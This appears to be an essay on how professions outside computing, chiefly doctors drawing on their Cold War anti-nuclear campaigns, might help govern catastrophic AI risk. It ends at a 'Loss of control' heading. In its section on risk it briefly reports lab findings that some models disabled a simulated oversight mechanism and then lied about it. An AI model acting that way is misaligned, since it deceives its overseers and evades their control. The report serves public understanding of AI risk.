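# What organized professions outside computing can contribute to governing catastrophic AI risk

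## What is being asked of professions, and which ones?

A profession is an occupation with specialist training, a code of conduct and a recognised body that can admit, discipline or speak for its members. Medicine and law are familiar examples, and actuaries, accountants and civil engineers are organised in much the same way. Members of professions sometimes use their standing to speak about dangers well outside their daily work. During the Cold War, doctors in the United States, the Soviet Union and elsewhere gained an audience when they spoke about nuclear war, although they had neither built nor commanded the weapons. Doctors could now do the same for advanced artificial intelligence, as could lawyers, insurers, actuaries, biologists, safety engineers and auditors.

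Most of the people who build AI do not belong to a profession in this sense. Texas and many Canadian provinces license software engineers, but in 1999 the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, withdrew from a joint effort to professionalise software engineering because it objected to state licences. An AI researcher who falsifies a safety test can be fired but can still look for another job, whereas a doctor who falsifies trial results can lose the right to practise.

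### Who speaks for doctors

A headline that begins "Doctors warn" may refer to several kinds of body, which differ considerably in authority and freedom to speak.

A professional association can claim to speak for a whole profession, which gives it influence with politicians. But it has to keep the support of members who disagree with one another, and outsiders may suspect it of protecting its members' interests. The American Medical Association, for example, published a framework in August 2026 on the physician's role in the age of AI. Axios, in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), reported the association's view that doctors must stay central to patient care and that AI cannot replace them. This position is about clinical work, but inevitably also about the members' livelihoods.

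A licensing body decides who may practise. Its decisions have the force of law, but only over a narrow field. Utah's Medical Licensing Board can take away a doctor's licence, but an AI system has no licence to take away. When the board called for the suspension of a pilot scheme in which an AI system renews prescriptions, the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy continued the pilot, according to Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026). In the letter, eleven organisations urged the federation to rally other state boards against such systems.

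A campaigning group is a voluntary group of professionals formed around one cause. The classic medical example is International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, which American and Soviet doctors founded in 1980. A new one is Physicians for AI Safety, which launched in September 2026 and was described shortly afterwards in Deaton's *Physicians For AI Safety* (2026). Such a group can say whatever its members agree on, as bluntly as they like, but it speaks only for the people who joined. In 2023, members of the anti-nuclear group helped write an article in *BMJ Global Health* that called AI "an existential threat to humanity". Axios, in *Docs warn about AI's "existential threat to humanity"* (2023), attributed the warning to "docs", which is fair shorthand, though the people who wrote the article had no mandate from doctors in general.

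Unions and churches matter here only where they act together with professional bodies. Both are organised, often more tightly than professions are, but a union bargains for workers whatever their training, and a church speaks from faith. A church's public authority has never rested on technical competence, even when clergy were counted with doctors and lawyers among the learned professions.

### The risk in question

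Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that AI causes death or disruption on the scale of a severe pandemic or worse, up to human extinction. This definition excludes most disputes about AI, including those over biased decisions, lost jobs and wrongly renewed prescriptions. The two main routes to harm on this scale are misuse and loss of control.

Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, for example to make a biological weapon. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies, cites a study in which o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, did better than 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Making a weapon also requires acquiring equipment and regulated materials and carrying out difficult procedures by hand, and some experts think these obstacles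 remain serious for a novice.

Researchers cannot directly test whether AI models help people make biological weapons, because a realistic experiment might breach the Biological Weapons Convention. Instead, they run "uplift studies" on harmless substitute tasks, such as culturing a low-risk bacterium, and compare participants who have an AI model to help them with participants who have only the internet. Early studies found little or no effect. A later one, published by Anthropic, found that models without safeguards helped substantially. Microbiologists are better placed than computer scientists to judge how far success with a low-risk bacterium predicts success with a dangerous one.

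Loss of control means that AI systems pursue aims that their developers did not intend and cannot stop. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with an AI agent that researchers trained to collect a coin in a video game. During training, the coin always sat in the same place. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent had learned something other than what its trainers meant to teach, and nothing in its earlier behaviour had revealed this. Such a failure hardly matters in a game, but it could matter a great deal in a system that can also hide what it is doing. There are laboratory hints of such concealment. When researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it.

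To cause a catastrophe, a system would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives it enough access to do damage. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, judged that the systems of the time lacked the ability. AI has progressed quickly since then, particularly at doing AI research, which matters for loss of control because systems that improve their successors could advance faster than people can supervise them. In November 2026, METR, a research group that assesses AI models from outside the companies, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

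The risk could be low today and high later, and experts disagree about the later risk. Bengio and colleagues cite some who find human extinction plausible and others who find it implausible, either because they think AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. Personal estimates became front-page news in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, an Axios article, reported this alongside the 10% to 20% that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has given for extinction, and the 25% that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given for things going "really, really badly". These estimates are not directly comparable, because Hubinger's has a deadline and Amodei's includes outcomes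 short of extinction. None is based on past cases, since there are none, and Axios noted that people inside a laboratory may say 10% simply to express enormous uncertainty.

### Why anyone is asking outsiders

The best-known attempt to put the danger on the public agenda was the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence released on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It called for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers wanted to make the subject easier to raise and to show people who took it seriously how many others did. Because the sentence contains no probability or remedy, people who disagreed about both could sign it.

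Many signatories of the 2023 statement on AI extinction risk came from outside computing. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed legal scholars, economists, physicists and pandemic scientists, among others. The constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe and the climate scientist Alan Robock both signed. But the signatories acted as individuals, so the statement did not commit any bar association, medical board or engineering institution to anything.

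The heads of three frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable AI models) also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Amodei. Their signatures made the warning hard to dismiss as uninformed, but critics could easily call it salesmanship. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the AI industry itself has imposed the extinction story. Many people also read Hubinger's estimate as fear marketing, because it came a few weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public.

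Even if Ball is wrong, a company has reasons both to exaggerate its product's power and to play down its danger, and outsiders cannot easily tell which motive is behind a given announcement. Bengio and colleagues add a more ordinary economic problem. Much of the harm from an AI system would fall on people who are neither its makers nor its customers, while a developer that delays a release for further testing may lose business to a less careful rival.

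The developers also hold most of the evidence. They know what data went into a model, which safety problems came up during development and how the model scored on internal tests, but they publish only some of this. Outsiders cannot rebuild a leading model to check, because training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The models outsiders can use may also be weaker than the ones the companies run internally. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is unusually long and detailed, but it is a redacted version of the company's assessment of its own models, and in one section Claude, the company's own AI, reviews that assessment.

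Outside evaluators have had more access than anyone else, on terms that the developer sets. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's case. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or strike out any passage, but struck out nothing. The next engagement, for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), went deeper. Anthropic provided extensive internal data, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its broad conclusions and say where it had relied on missing material.

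A committee of the British House of Commons then asked about the redactions. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the unredacted report because it contained highly sensitive commercial information. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess. The reason may well be sincere, since publishing methods for faster AI research could make the race more dangerous. But an elected committee then has to take the evidence on trust from a company with an interest in it.

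Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, relying on a comparison with accounting. Accountants who audit a company must meet legal standards of independence, and would normally count as conflicted if they had lived with or dated the people whose books they were checking. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges credits METR for its candour but objects that AI evaluation has nothing like the rules that would force a conflicted accountant to step aside.

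In the filing for its share sale, Anthropic told prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and wants a second prospectus for the public. Investors get these disclosures because securities law requires them and lawyers and accountants stake their reputations on them.

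The case for bringing in outsiders rests partly on their having less to gain, which is a weaker reason than it looks. Professions have interests of their own, as the American Medical Association's defence of its members' role shows, and being a doctor or an actuary does not give someone access to Anthropic's files.

### What a profession can supply

Specialist knowledge is the obvious contribution, but its relevance depends heavily on the profession and the route to harm. Biologists can judge whether an AI model's advice would get a novice past the hard steps in making a pathogen. Doctors know what mass casualties do to a health service, but they are laypeople on how a neural network acquires its aims. Safety engineers know how to build a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. With AI, however, they would lack much of the material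 they usually work with. Mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability targets, and Bengio and colleagues report that computer scientists cannot yet give comparable assurances for AI.

Professions can also lend public trust. The hope is for a messenger effect, in which an audience responds differently to the same message because of who delivers it. The events of September 2026 may suggest that insiders have more of this effect than outsiders. Hinton and others had been giving estimates like Hubinger's for years, but the public uproar came when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that drew over 110 million views, and Hubinger, still employed there, backed him. Timing may explain much of the response, given the coming share sale and the recent jump in what AI could do.

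Professional contacts across borders matter because AI development is concentrated in two countries. According to figures reproduced by Bengio and colleagues, the United States produced 64.5% of the notable AI models of 2024 and China 24.2%. Each government may hesitate to slow its own developers if it believes the other will not do the same. Doctors, biologists and engineers in both countries read the same journals and attend the same conferences, and they can sometimes keep talking when officials have stopped.

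The last contribution is approval or labour that others need, which a profession can withhold by refusing to sign, certify, insure or take part. Withheld approval is the only one of the four that can stop something without first persuading anybody, but it works only where others need the profession's consent to proceed. Anthropic could not have offered its shares to the American public without an independent accountant's report on its financial statements. Its dealings with METR were voluntary, as was most of what developers did to manage catastrophic risk when Bengio and colleagues surveyed the field in February 2026.

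## How did doctors become credible on nuclear war?

Nobody needed a doctor's consent to build or test a nuclear weapon, so doctors who objected had to rely on their knowledge and the public's trust. Alexander (2013), in *The origins of Physicians for Social Responsibility (PSR)*, recalls that the prevailing view in organised American medicine in the 1950s was that nuclear weapons were a political question on which doctors had no particular expertise. The American Medical Association was putting its energy into resisting "socialized" medicine.

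### Fallout and milk teeth

Albert Schweitzer, who ran a hospital in Gabon and had won the Nobel Peace Prize, was probably the first doctor to reach a mass audience about nuclear weapons. His 1957 *Declaration of Conscience* warned that nuclear testing endangered health. The public already had some reason to worry, because in 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll had severely irradiated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat 85 miles away. *Why and How Should Physicians Mitigate Threats of Nuclear War?* (Lee, Kellis and colleagues, 2025) credits the declaration with swaying Western opinion. It argues that protests and unfavorable polls then put moral pressure on President Eisenhower, who suspended American tests in 1958.

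Schweitzer had moral authority but was not a radiation specialist, and some specialists disagreed with the alarm. Shields Warren, a famous pathologist who advised presidents, said there was no evidence of any medical risk from low-level radiation. The critics needed measurements to rebut an expert like Warren.

Herman Kalckar, a biochemist at Johns Hopkins University, suggested in August 1958 that children's milk teeth could show how much strontium-90 they had absorbed. Nuclear explosions produce strontium-90, which is radioactive and behaves chemically like calcium. It falls with rain and snow, passes from soil into grass and from cows into milk, and ends up in children's growing bones and teeth. A milk tooth retains strontium-90 that the child absorbed while the tooth was forming, and because children shed these teeth naturally, getting them is painless and free. The blog Lawyers, Guns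 and Money explains that collecting them was somewhat urgent, because children in the late 1950s were losing teeth that had formed before the hydrogen bomb tests of 1952 and 1954. Once those teeth were thrown away, there would be no baseline.

The Greater St Louis Citizens' Committee for Nuclear Information, a group of scientists and other residents, took up the idea that December. Louise Reiss, a physician, directed the St Louis Baby Tooth Survey, according to the Missouri Encyclopedia, and a committee of women volunteers organised the collection. The Committee for Nuclear Information's booklet *Baby Tooth Survey* describes how forms went out through schools, libraries and drugstores. In the spring of 1960 the mayor proclaimed a Tooth Survey Week, and 10,000 teeth arrived in a single month. The volunteers left the scientific work to a laboratory that Washington University's School of Dentistry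 set up with a grant of $197,454 from the US Public Health Service. This federal funding made the results harder to dismiss as propaganda.

One tooth holds too little strontium-90 to measure reliably. The laboratory therefore pooled teeth from children of similar age, burned them to ash, chemically separated the strontium and counted its radioactive decays. It reported radioactivity per gram of calcium to compare batches of different sizes.

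The survey had gathered over 300,000 teeth by the time it ended in 1970, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland*. The UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity* puts the total at 320,000, about 100,000 of which the researchers never used. Average strontium-90 levels were higher in St Louis than in most of the other American and Canadian areas studied. The average child born there in 1963 had about 50 times as much in their teeth as one born in 1950.

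These results showed that fallout had reached the children, not only fishermen in the Pacific. The survey did not follow the children's later health, so it could not show whether any of them had fallen ill, and it did not refute Warren's claim about risk.

### A bomb on Boston

In March 1961 Alexander and two other doctors went to a house in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to hear the British disarmament campaigner Philip Noel-Baker. One of them was Bernard Lown, a Harvard cardiologist who had recently developed a new kind of defibrillator. Within days Lown was holding meetings at home for what became Physicians for Social Responsibility, a campaigning group. In *The Final Epidemic*, the first chapter of his memoir, Lown (2008) says that the members "knew next to nothing about atomic weapons and radiation biology". They looked for medical literature on what a hydrogen bomb would do to a city, found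 nothing satisfactory, and decided to write it themselves.

The group took its attack scenario from hearings that Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had held in 1959 on a nuclear strike against the United States. In that scenario, ten weapons with a combined force of 56 megatons would fall on Massachusetts. *Chain Reactions* (Miller, 2018) describes the Boston part of the attack as a 20-megaton bomb on the city and an 8-megaton bomb on an air force base about 20 miles away. The doctors estimated the effects from published data on Hiroshima, Nagasaki and the firestorms that conventional bombing had caused in Hamburg. They calculated that everything within four miles of the main explosion would be destroyed, including most of the area's hospitals. Lown's twelve-year-old daughter helped by counting the hospital beds in each zone.

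The most effective passage calculated how long the surviving doctors would need to see every injured person. Greater Boston had 6,500 doctors, and the group assumed that 10% of them, or 650, would be alive, uninjured and able to work. Each would face about 1,700 injured people, which implies roughly 1.1 million injured in all. If a doctor spent ten minutes on each patient and worked twenty hours a day, seeing all 1,700 once would take 17,000 minutes, or just over fourteen days. Lown gives a range of eight to fourteen days. At fifteen minutes per patient, still very little for someone with burns and internal injuries, it would take 25,500 minutes, or about three weeks, and many patients would die long before their turn.

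The inputs are uncertain, and the published accounts disagree on them. Lown's memoir gives a million people fatally injured and another half a million injured but likely to survive, which would mean about 2,300 patients per doctor. Miller reports two million immediate deaths and one million injured, or about 1,500 patients per doctor. At fifteen minutes each, the first round of consultations would last between 19 and 29 days. The difference hardly matters, because even if half of Boston's doctors were unhurt, the round would take roughly four to six days, without X-rays, blood, drugs or beds. The assumption that only 10% would be unhurt is close to what happened in Hiroshima, where the bomb killed or injured 270 of the city's 298 doctors and left 9% unharmed, according to the Peace and Health Blog (2008).

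This led the group to the medical-consequences argument, which became the standard case for doctors' involvement. A nuclear attack would injure far more people than any health service could treat, and it would also destroy much of the health service. Medicine would therefore have almost nothing to offer afterwards. When doctors cannot treat a condition, they try to prevent it, so they should try to prevent nuclear war. The group called this "a new area of preventive medicine", and the phrase was important because it made a political aim part of a doctor's ordinary duties.

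Getting the articles into *The New England Journal of Medicine* mattered almost as much as writing them. The journal belonged to the conservative Massachusetts Medical Society. Its editor, Joseph Garland, at first refused the articles, saying the subject was political and the owners would fire him. He changed his mind after reading the manuscripts over a weekend. In Alexander's account, the articles still faced strong opposition from the editorial board. They came out on 31 May 1962, and both of Boston's leading newspapers covered them on the front page.

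Lown expected the Pentagon to attack the findings. Instead, members of the armed services sent nearly 600 requests for reprints and asked whether the group would act as consultants. Lown took the lack of criticism as confirmation, but the military may have seen no advantage in prolonging the story. Still, the requests suggest that people with access to better information did not dismiss the papers.

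### How much the doctors contributed to the test ban

In the summer of 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space. People in St Louis have long claimed that the city's baby tooth survey helped bring about the agreement. *Baby teeth from the '50s still helping medicine* (St. Louis Beacon, 2008) says that rising radioactivity in more than 300,000 teeth, together with an increase in childhood cancers, convinced President Kennedy to sign. *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* (The Appendix, 2014) also says the survey persuaded him.

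The dates don't fit the strong version of this story. The survey reached 300,000 teeth only towards its end in 1970. The fifty-fold increase cannot have influenced Kennedy, because a child born in 1963 would not start losing teeth until about 1969. Any results that reached the White House in time came from children born in the 1950s, before the heaviest fallout. The government also had its own evidence, since the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, had been collecting human tissue from around the world (Alvarez and Mangano, 2022). Alvarez and Mangano make the more modest and more plausible claim that the survey played a role in the treaty's ratification.

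Before the Senate voted on ratifying the treaty, the White House telephoned Lown to suggest that Physicians for Social Responsibility pay for newspaper advertisements in midwestern states whose senators opposed it, and the group did so. Lown argues that Kennedy's staff would never have called without the *New England Journal* papers. That seems right, and the call is good evidence that politicians saw doctors as useful messengers. But Kennedy had already chosen the policy by then and wanted help selling it. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, far more than the necessary two-thirds, so a few advertisements probably did not decide the matter. Lown also reports, though it weakens the case for his own group's influence, that Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, gave major credit to two other organisations, the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy and Women Strike for Peace.

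A diplomatic explanation begins with the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which gave both superpowers a strong motive to agree on something quickly. Each could detect the other's atmospheric tests from a distance. Small underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes, so a complete ban would have required on-site inspections, and the two governments could not agree on how many. They therefore banned the tests they could monitor without inspections.

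The tests that the treaty banned were also the ones that put strontium-90 into milk, so its terms fit either explanation. The timing favours the diplomatic one. Fear of fallout helped bring about Eisenhower's suspension of testing in 1958, before the tooth survey had collected anything, but it did not stop Kennedy from resuming atmospheric tests in 1962, when the survey was in full operation. On this evidence, alarm about fallout made a ban popular and easier to ratify, and doctors and dentists were among several groups that kept the public well informed about the danger. The crisis and the problem of inspection better explain why an agreement came in 1963 and why it did not cover underground tests. Even Alexander, who thinks that public opinion strongly influenced the politicians, cites the dispute over inspections as a reason the broader treaty failed.

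### From campaigners to associations

The treaty took the tests out of sight, and many of the doctors turned to Vietnam and other causes. Physicians for Social Responsibility dwindled until Helen Caldicott and others revived it in 1978. As relations between the superpowers worsened, the group and medical schools held public symposia in major American cities. Speakers followed the Boston method of assuming that a bomb of a given size had hit a city the audience knew, then working out what would be left of its hospitals. By then, they could also use casualty figures published by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment for a one-megaton explosion over Detroit.

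This time the established bodies joined in. In December 1981 the American Medical Association, which had stayed out of the debate twenty years earlier, accepted that there could be no adequate medical response to a nuclear war. The American College of Physicians (1982) adopted much the same position the following April. From 1983 the Association's journal, *JAMA*, marked each anniversary of Hiroshima with a special issue on nuclear weapons. None of these bodies had discovered anything new about burns or radiation since 1962, but doctors could now repeat the argument without joining a campaign.

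### The British Medical Association checks the government's figures

In Britain the argument became a dispute over numbers. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for civil defence, had a computer model for estimating the effects of an attack. Its technical report, *Blast overpressure and fallout radiation dose models for casualty assessment* (1983), describes two programs. One calculated the peak blast pressure at the centre of every kilometre square in the country, and the other calculated the radiation dose a person would receive from seven days in the open.

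The ministry did not publish this work. In 1982 Stan Openshaw, a geographer at Newcastle University, obtained a report on the methods "by devious means", as Steadman wrote in *Operation Teapot*. Openshaw, Steadman and others in the campaigning group Scientists Against Nuclear Arms used the report to rebuild the model. They then ran the same attacks through a second model, using the US Department of Defense's published methods. Its estimate of deaths and injuries was roughly twice as high.

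The two models predicted the same pressure at a given distance from a bomb, but different casualties from that pressure. The Home Office relied on statistics from the German bombing of London in the Second World War, but a nuclear blast wave lasts much longer than one from a conventional bomb, so it does more damage at the same peak pressure. German bombs killed about one Londoner per ton of explosive, while the atomic bombs killed six people per equivalent ton, partly through heat and radiation. The Home Office model also excluded burns and fires. Steadman, who was a party to the dispute, thinks the ministry wanted to play down the danger, but it could have kept using forty-year-old data without intending to deceive anyone.

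The British Medical Association had begun its own inquiry in 1981, after its members passed a resolution. Sir John Stallworthy chaired it, and the Association invited evidence from anyone, according to the Wellcome Collection's *Papers concerning BMA Board of Science and Education Reports*. Over eighteen months the panel compared the Home Office's estimates with others, including those of the Office of Technology Assessment, and found the government's figures much lower than most. Young's *Medics and the bomb* sets out the main differences. The panel expected two to three million deaths from burns, which the Home Office did not count. Government estimates of deaths from fallout were below a million, others were as high as 11 million, and the panel leaned towards the higher ones. It also thought the attack could be three to four times heavier than the government assumed.

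Only some of these disagreements were medical. Medical training helps a doctor judge whether burns would kill people, but not how many warheads the Soviet Union would fire. Kenneth Clarke, then a health minister, made this objection in a written answer in Hansard (1983), the record of Parliament. He said the report's conclusions rested largely on opinions about politics and defence, particularly the likely scale of an attack. Clarke had a point, but until 1981 the Home Office itself had assumed an attack of about 200 megatons, close to the figure the Association's experts preferred.

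But the main conclusion did not depend on the size of the attack. *Doctors and the bomb* (1983), a leading article in the Association's journal, compared the 650,000 people who would have major burns after a single one-megaton bomb over London in daytime with the 136,000 acute beds in all the National Health Service hospitals in England and Wales. That is nearly five burned patients for every bed, assuming that every bed was empty and every hospital intact. The report concluded that the health service could not cope with even one such bomb. A Hiroshima-sized bomb over a major city would probably overwhelm it too.

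The government could not easily deny this, because an official booklet had admitted in 1958 that a nuclear attack would injure far more people than an expanded hospital service could handle. In private, the Home Office tried to discredit the new report, writing to scientific advisers that it was "strongly influenced by CND-type propaganda" (CND was the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, Britain's mass protest movement). The *Daily Mail* called the report "quack Kremlinology".

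Two years later, the Home Office minister Lord Glenarthur gave the House of Lords a more serious reply. He said the American methods assumed people without warning in lightly built houses, whereas the British would have warning and sturdier homes (Hansard, 1985). These differences could reduce casualties, but they do not justify leaving out burns and fires entirely. Glenarthur also admitted that the ministry was still reviewing its estimates of blast damage. The following year, a minister told the Commons that the government made no detailed estimates of casualties (Hansard, 1986).

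### Why the Association counted for more

Britain already had a medical campaigning group that made the same argument. Health professionals had founded the Medical Campaign Against Nuclear Weapons in 1980, and it had about 3,500 members by 1985. *Transnational Professional Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War in Britain* (Laucht, 2017) describes how the group's authority depended on seeming objective, and how it could lose that authority by being too political or so neutral that it said nothing. The group was also accused of being pro-Soviet because it was affiliated with the movement that American and Soviet doctors had started.

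Anyone who joined such a group had already made up their mind about nuclear weapons, so people learned little from its verdict. The British Medical Association's members had joined for other reasons and disagreed about defence. The association could have found the government's estimates sound, and many of its members would have been relieved. Its elected representatives endorsed the report and, in the same debate, resolved to take no political stance on nuclear weapons (Josephs, *1983 to 1988*, 1989). This neutrality made the finding more useful to the campaigners than an endorsement of disarmament would have been.

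The independent casualty figures offer something close to a test of the messenger effect, because the numbers stayed the same while the source of their endorsement changed. Scientists Against Nuclear Arms had produced them, and a minister could dismiss a campaigning group with that name. After the Association examined the figures and judged them more realistic than the Home Office's, Lord Jenkins cited that judgment when he questioned the government in the Lords, and Glenarthur had to give technical reasons for rejecting the figures. This is only one episode, and nobody measured whether the public was any more convinced. Laucht, who has studied the British groups closely, calls it "problematic" even to try to gauge their impact.

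The Association was not entirely detached from the campaigners. Many campaigning doctors gave evidence to its inquiry, and its case against the Home Office drew on calculations by campaigning scientists. So the "propaganda" charge had some truth, because much of the material came from people with a cause. But the Association had this material judged by people who had not been chosen for their views.

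### What made the claims believable

Doctors had seen the injuries nuclear weapons cause: Japanese physicians had treated and studied the survivors of two atomic bombings, and the international movement later built its research on their data, according to IPPNW's *A brief history*. No one had seen a hydrogen bomb explode over a city, but the argument did not require much extrapolation. A small bomb had wiped out Hiroshima's medical services, so doctors could argue that one a thousand times as powerful would do at least as much damage to Boston's, without having to predict exactly how much.

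Their calculations were also easy to check. A newspaper reader could divide the number of injured by the number of surviving doctors, and anyone who disagreed with the 10% assumption could substitute another figure. The numbers of beds and doctors were public, as were the American data on blast. The Home Office had kept its model secret, and when outsiders finally examined it, it looked worse than it might have if the ministry had published and corrected it.

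Doctors were most persuasive when they kept to hospital capacity, which was plainly a medical question. They had less authority on other subjects. Lown's group told Americans that fires would suck the oxygen out of their shelters, which is a question for fire engineers. Lown believed this warning ended the national craze for shelters, but there is little evidence for that beyond his own word. The British panel gave a view on Soviet targeting, which left it open to Clarke's reply.

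Doctors were also more credible because they had no obvious way to profit. Lown's colleagues turned down the Pentagon's approaches because their work would have become secret. Garland thought he might lose his job for publishing. Most British doctors worked in a government-funded health service, and they were telling the government that its plans would not work. Physicists knew far more about the weapons, but many had helped to build them or still worked for the state. Britain's Atomic Scientists' Association, founded in 1946, sent its statements on contentious issues to the UK Atomic Energy Authority for approval before publishing them.

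This advantage weakened once doctors began to say how military money should be spent instead. In 1984 the British Medical Association's annual meeting called for a massive transfer of resources from the military to health and welfare around the world. In 1985 the Medical Campaign Against Nuclear Weapons launched "Treatment Not Trident", which Laucht (2018), in *‘Treatment Not Trident’*, describes as its first national campaign. The group asked the government to cancel a new nuclear submarine system and spend the savings on foreign aid and the health service, including new hospitals and kidney machines. The proposal may have been sensible, but doctors were now asking the public to take their advice on a budget from which their own hospitals stood to gain.

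## Does the doctors' argument about nuclear war carry over to AI?

The medical-consequences argument breaks down into four steps, each of which can be tested on AI:

1. Doctors could not treat most of the victims of a nuclear war.
2. What doctors cannot treat, they must prevent.
3. Doctors are well placed to judge what they can treat.
4. Doctors should therefore press for prevention.

The American College of Physicians' *The Medical Consequences of Radiation Accidents and Nuclear War* (1982) cites official estimates that one bomb on Detroit would injure 500,000 people and leave at most 5,000 of the area's 18,000 hospital beds relatively undamaged. To show what a single burned patient needs, it describes a 22-year-old man with third-degree burns over 85% of his body. He received 281 units of plasma and 147 units of red blood cells, had six operations, and died on the thirty-third day.

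The same paper covers accidents at nuclear power stations, for which the College recommended preparation. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, it wanted doctors to learn to treat radiation injuries and health departments to hold drills. But it called medical planning for nuclear war futile. Its "only prevention" argument therefore applied just to disasters where medicine had next to nothing to offer, and an AI scenario has to meet the same condition before doctors can use the argument.

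### What "prevention" leaves open

Doctors who accepted all four steps could still disagree about what governments should do. The College asked Washington to continue international talks on mutual disarmament. Physicians for Social Responsibility's *Nuclear Disarmament* uses the slogan "Prevention Is the Only Cure" to argue for getting rid of the weapons. *The Family Physician and Nuclear War* (Brody, 1982) gave equally grim casualty figures but treated deterrence as the sane policy, and worried that American leaders were abandoning it for the idea of a winnable war. The choice between these views depends on whether keeping weapons ready prevents nuclear war or creates the danger of it, and knowing how many burned patients a hospital can take does not help anyone judge that.

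Some doctors saw the problem at the time. Wells, Kersten and colleagues (1981), in *The Nuclear Arms Race and the Physician*, asked in which direction physicians were supposed to lead, even if one granted the "questionable premise" that they had special expertise. Sir Douglas Black, president of the Royal College of Physicians, told the 1982 congress of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War in Cambridge that doctors had a duty to point out that nobody could feed or care for millions of survivors, but no "special mandate to dictate to politicians" how to avoid war. Barley (1982) recorded his opening speech in *The Second Congress of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War*, after attending as an observer for the Royal College of General Practitioners, which had advised its own president to stay away in case the meeting turned political.

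"Prevention" can mean even more things for AI than for nuclear war. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence, as Axios reported, while Anthropic supports "a coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing" AI development. A company that expects a careless rival to get there first can even present its own race for the lead as prevention, much as a government can present a missile as a way to keep the peace.

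### An engineered pandemic

In *Artificial general intelligence*, Armitage (2025) makes a doctor's case for acting on AI and cites the anti-nuclear movement as a precedent. One danger the article lists is a new pathogen made with AI's help. Some people already seem to be trying to misuse AI in biology. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes biological misuse among the seven areas of malicious activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

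A nuclear bomb destroys hospitals and kills their staff almost at once. A bad enough pandemic would also overwhelm hospitals, as Covid-19 did in many cities, but it would spread over weeks or months and leave the buildings standing. Doctors could still isolate patients, protect staff and treat some of the sick while laboratories worked on a vaccine. An engineered pathogen might spread faster than natural ones or resist existing drugs, in which case these measures would save fewer people, though probably still a great many.

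Copying the nuclear slogan would therefore be a mistake, because it would rule out useful preparations such as stockpiling masks. The College's advice on reactor accidents, which is to try to prevent them and also train for them, is a better model. Brody had good reason to reject civil defence against nuclear attack, because people who believed they could survive might let their leaders take greater risks. Pandemic planning doesn't have this drawback. Preparing hospitals for a virus doesn't make anyone more willing to release it, and may well make a terrorist less willing.

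Doctors are also better qualified to describe the effects of a pathogen made with an AI model's help than they were to describe those of nuclear war in 1962. Lown's group had to look up what blast and fire do to a city, whereas doctors already study infection, incubation and intensive care. Microbiologists would still have to judge how much the model would help someone make the pathogen.

### An attack that disables hospitals

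Armitage also describes cyberattacks that alter patients' records or interfere with monitors and diagnostic equipment. Such an attack would injure few people directly. Most of its victims would be people who were already ill or fell ill that week, and whom a working hospital would have saved.

Doctors could estimate their number much as Lown's group did for Boston, and nobody outside medicine could do it well. The doctors would count the patients who depend on ventilators, infusion pumps, dialysis or urgent laboratory results, then work out how long staff could keep them alive with paper notes and hand-operated equipment.

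The death toll would probably fall far short of a severe pandemic's, because the doctors and nurses would be unhurt and engineers could restore many of the machines. To kill on that scale, an attack would have to hit many countries at once and last for weeks, or cut off power and water too. Security engineers would have to judge how much of this one attacker could manage. Hospitals can also prepare by keeping offline backups and training staff to work without computers, so prevention is not the only remedy here either.

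The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of 272 AI experts, who named information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors. They do not seem to regard hospitals as the most obvious target. They also rated health care highly vulnerable, but to loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance on AI.

### Loss of control

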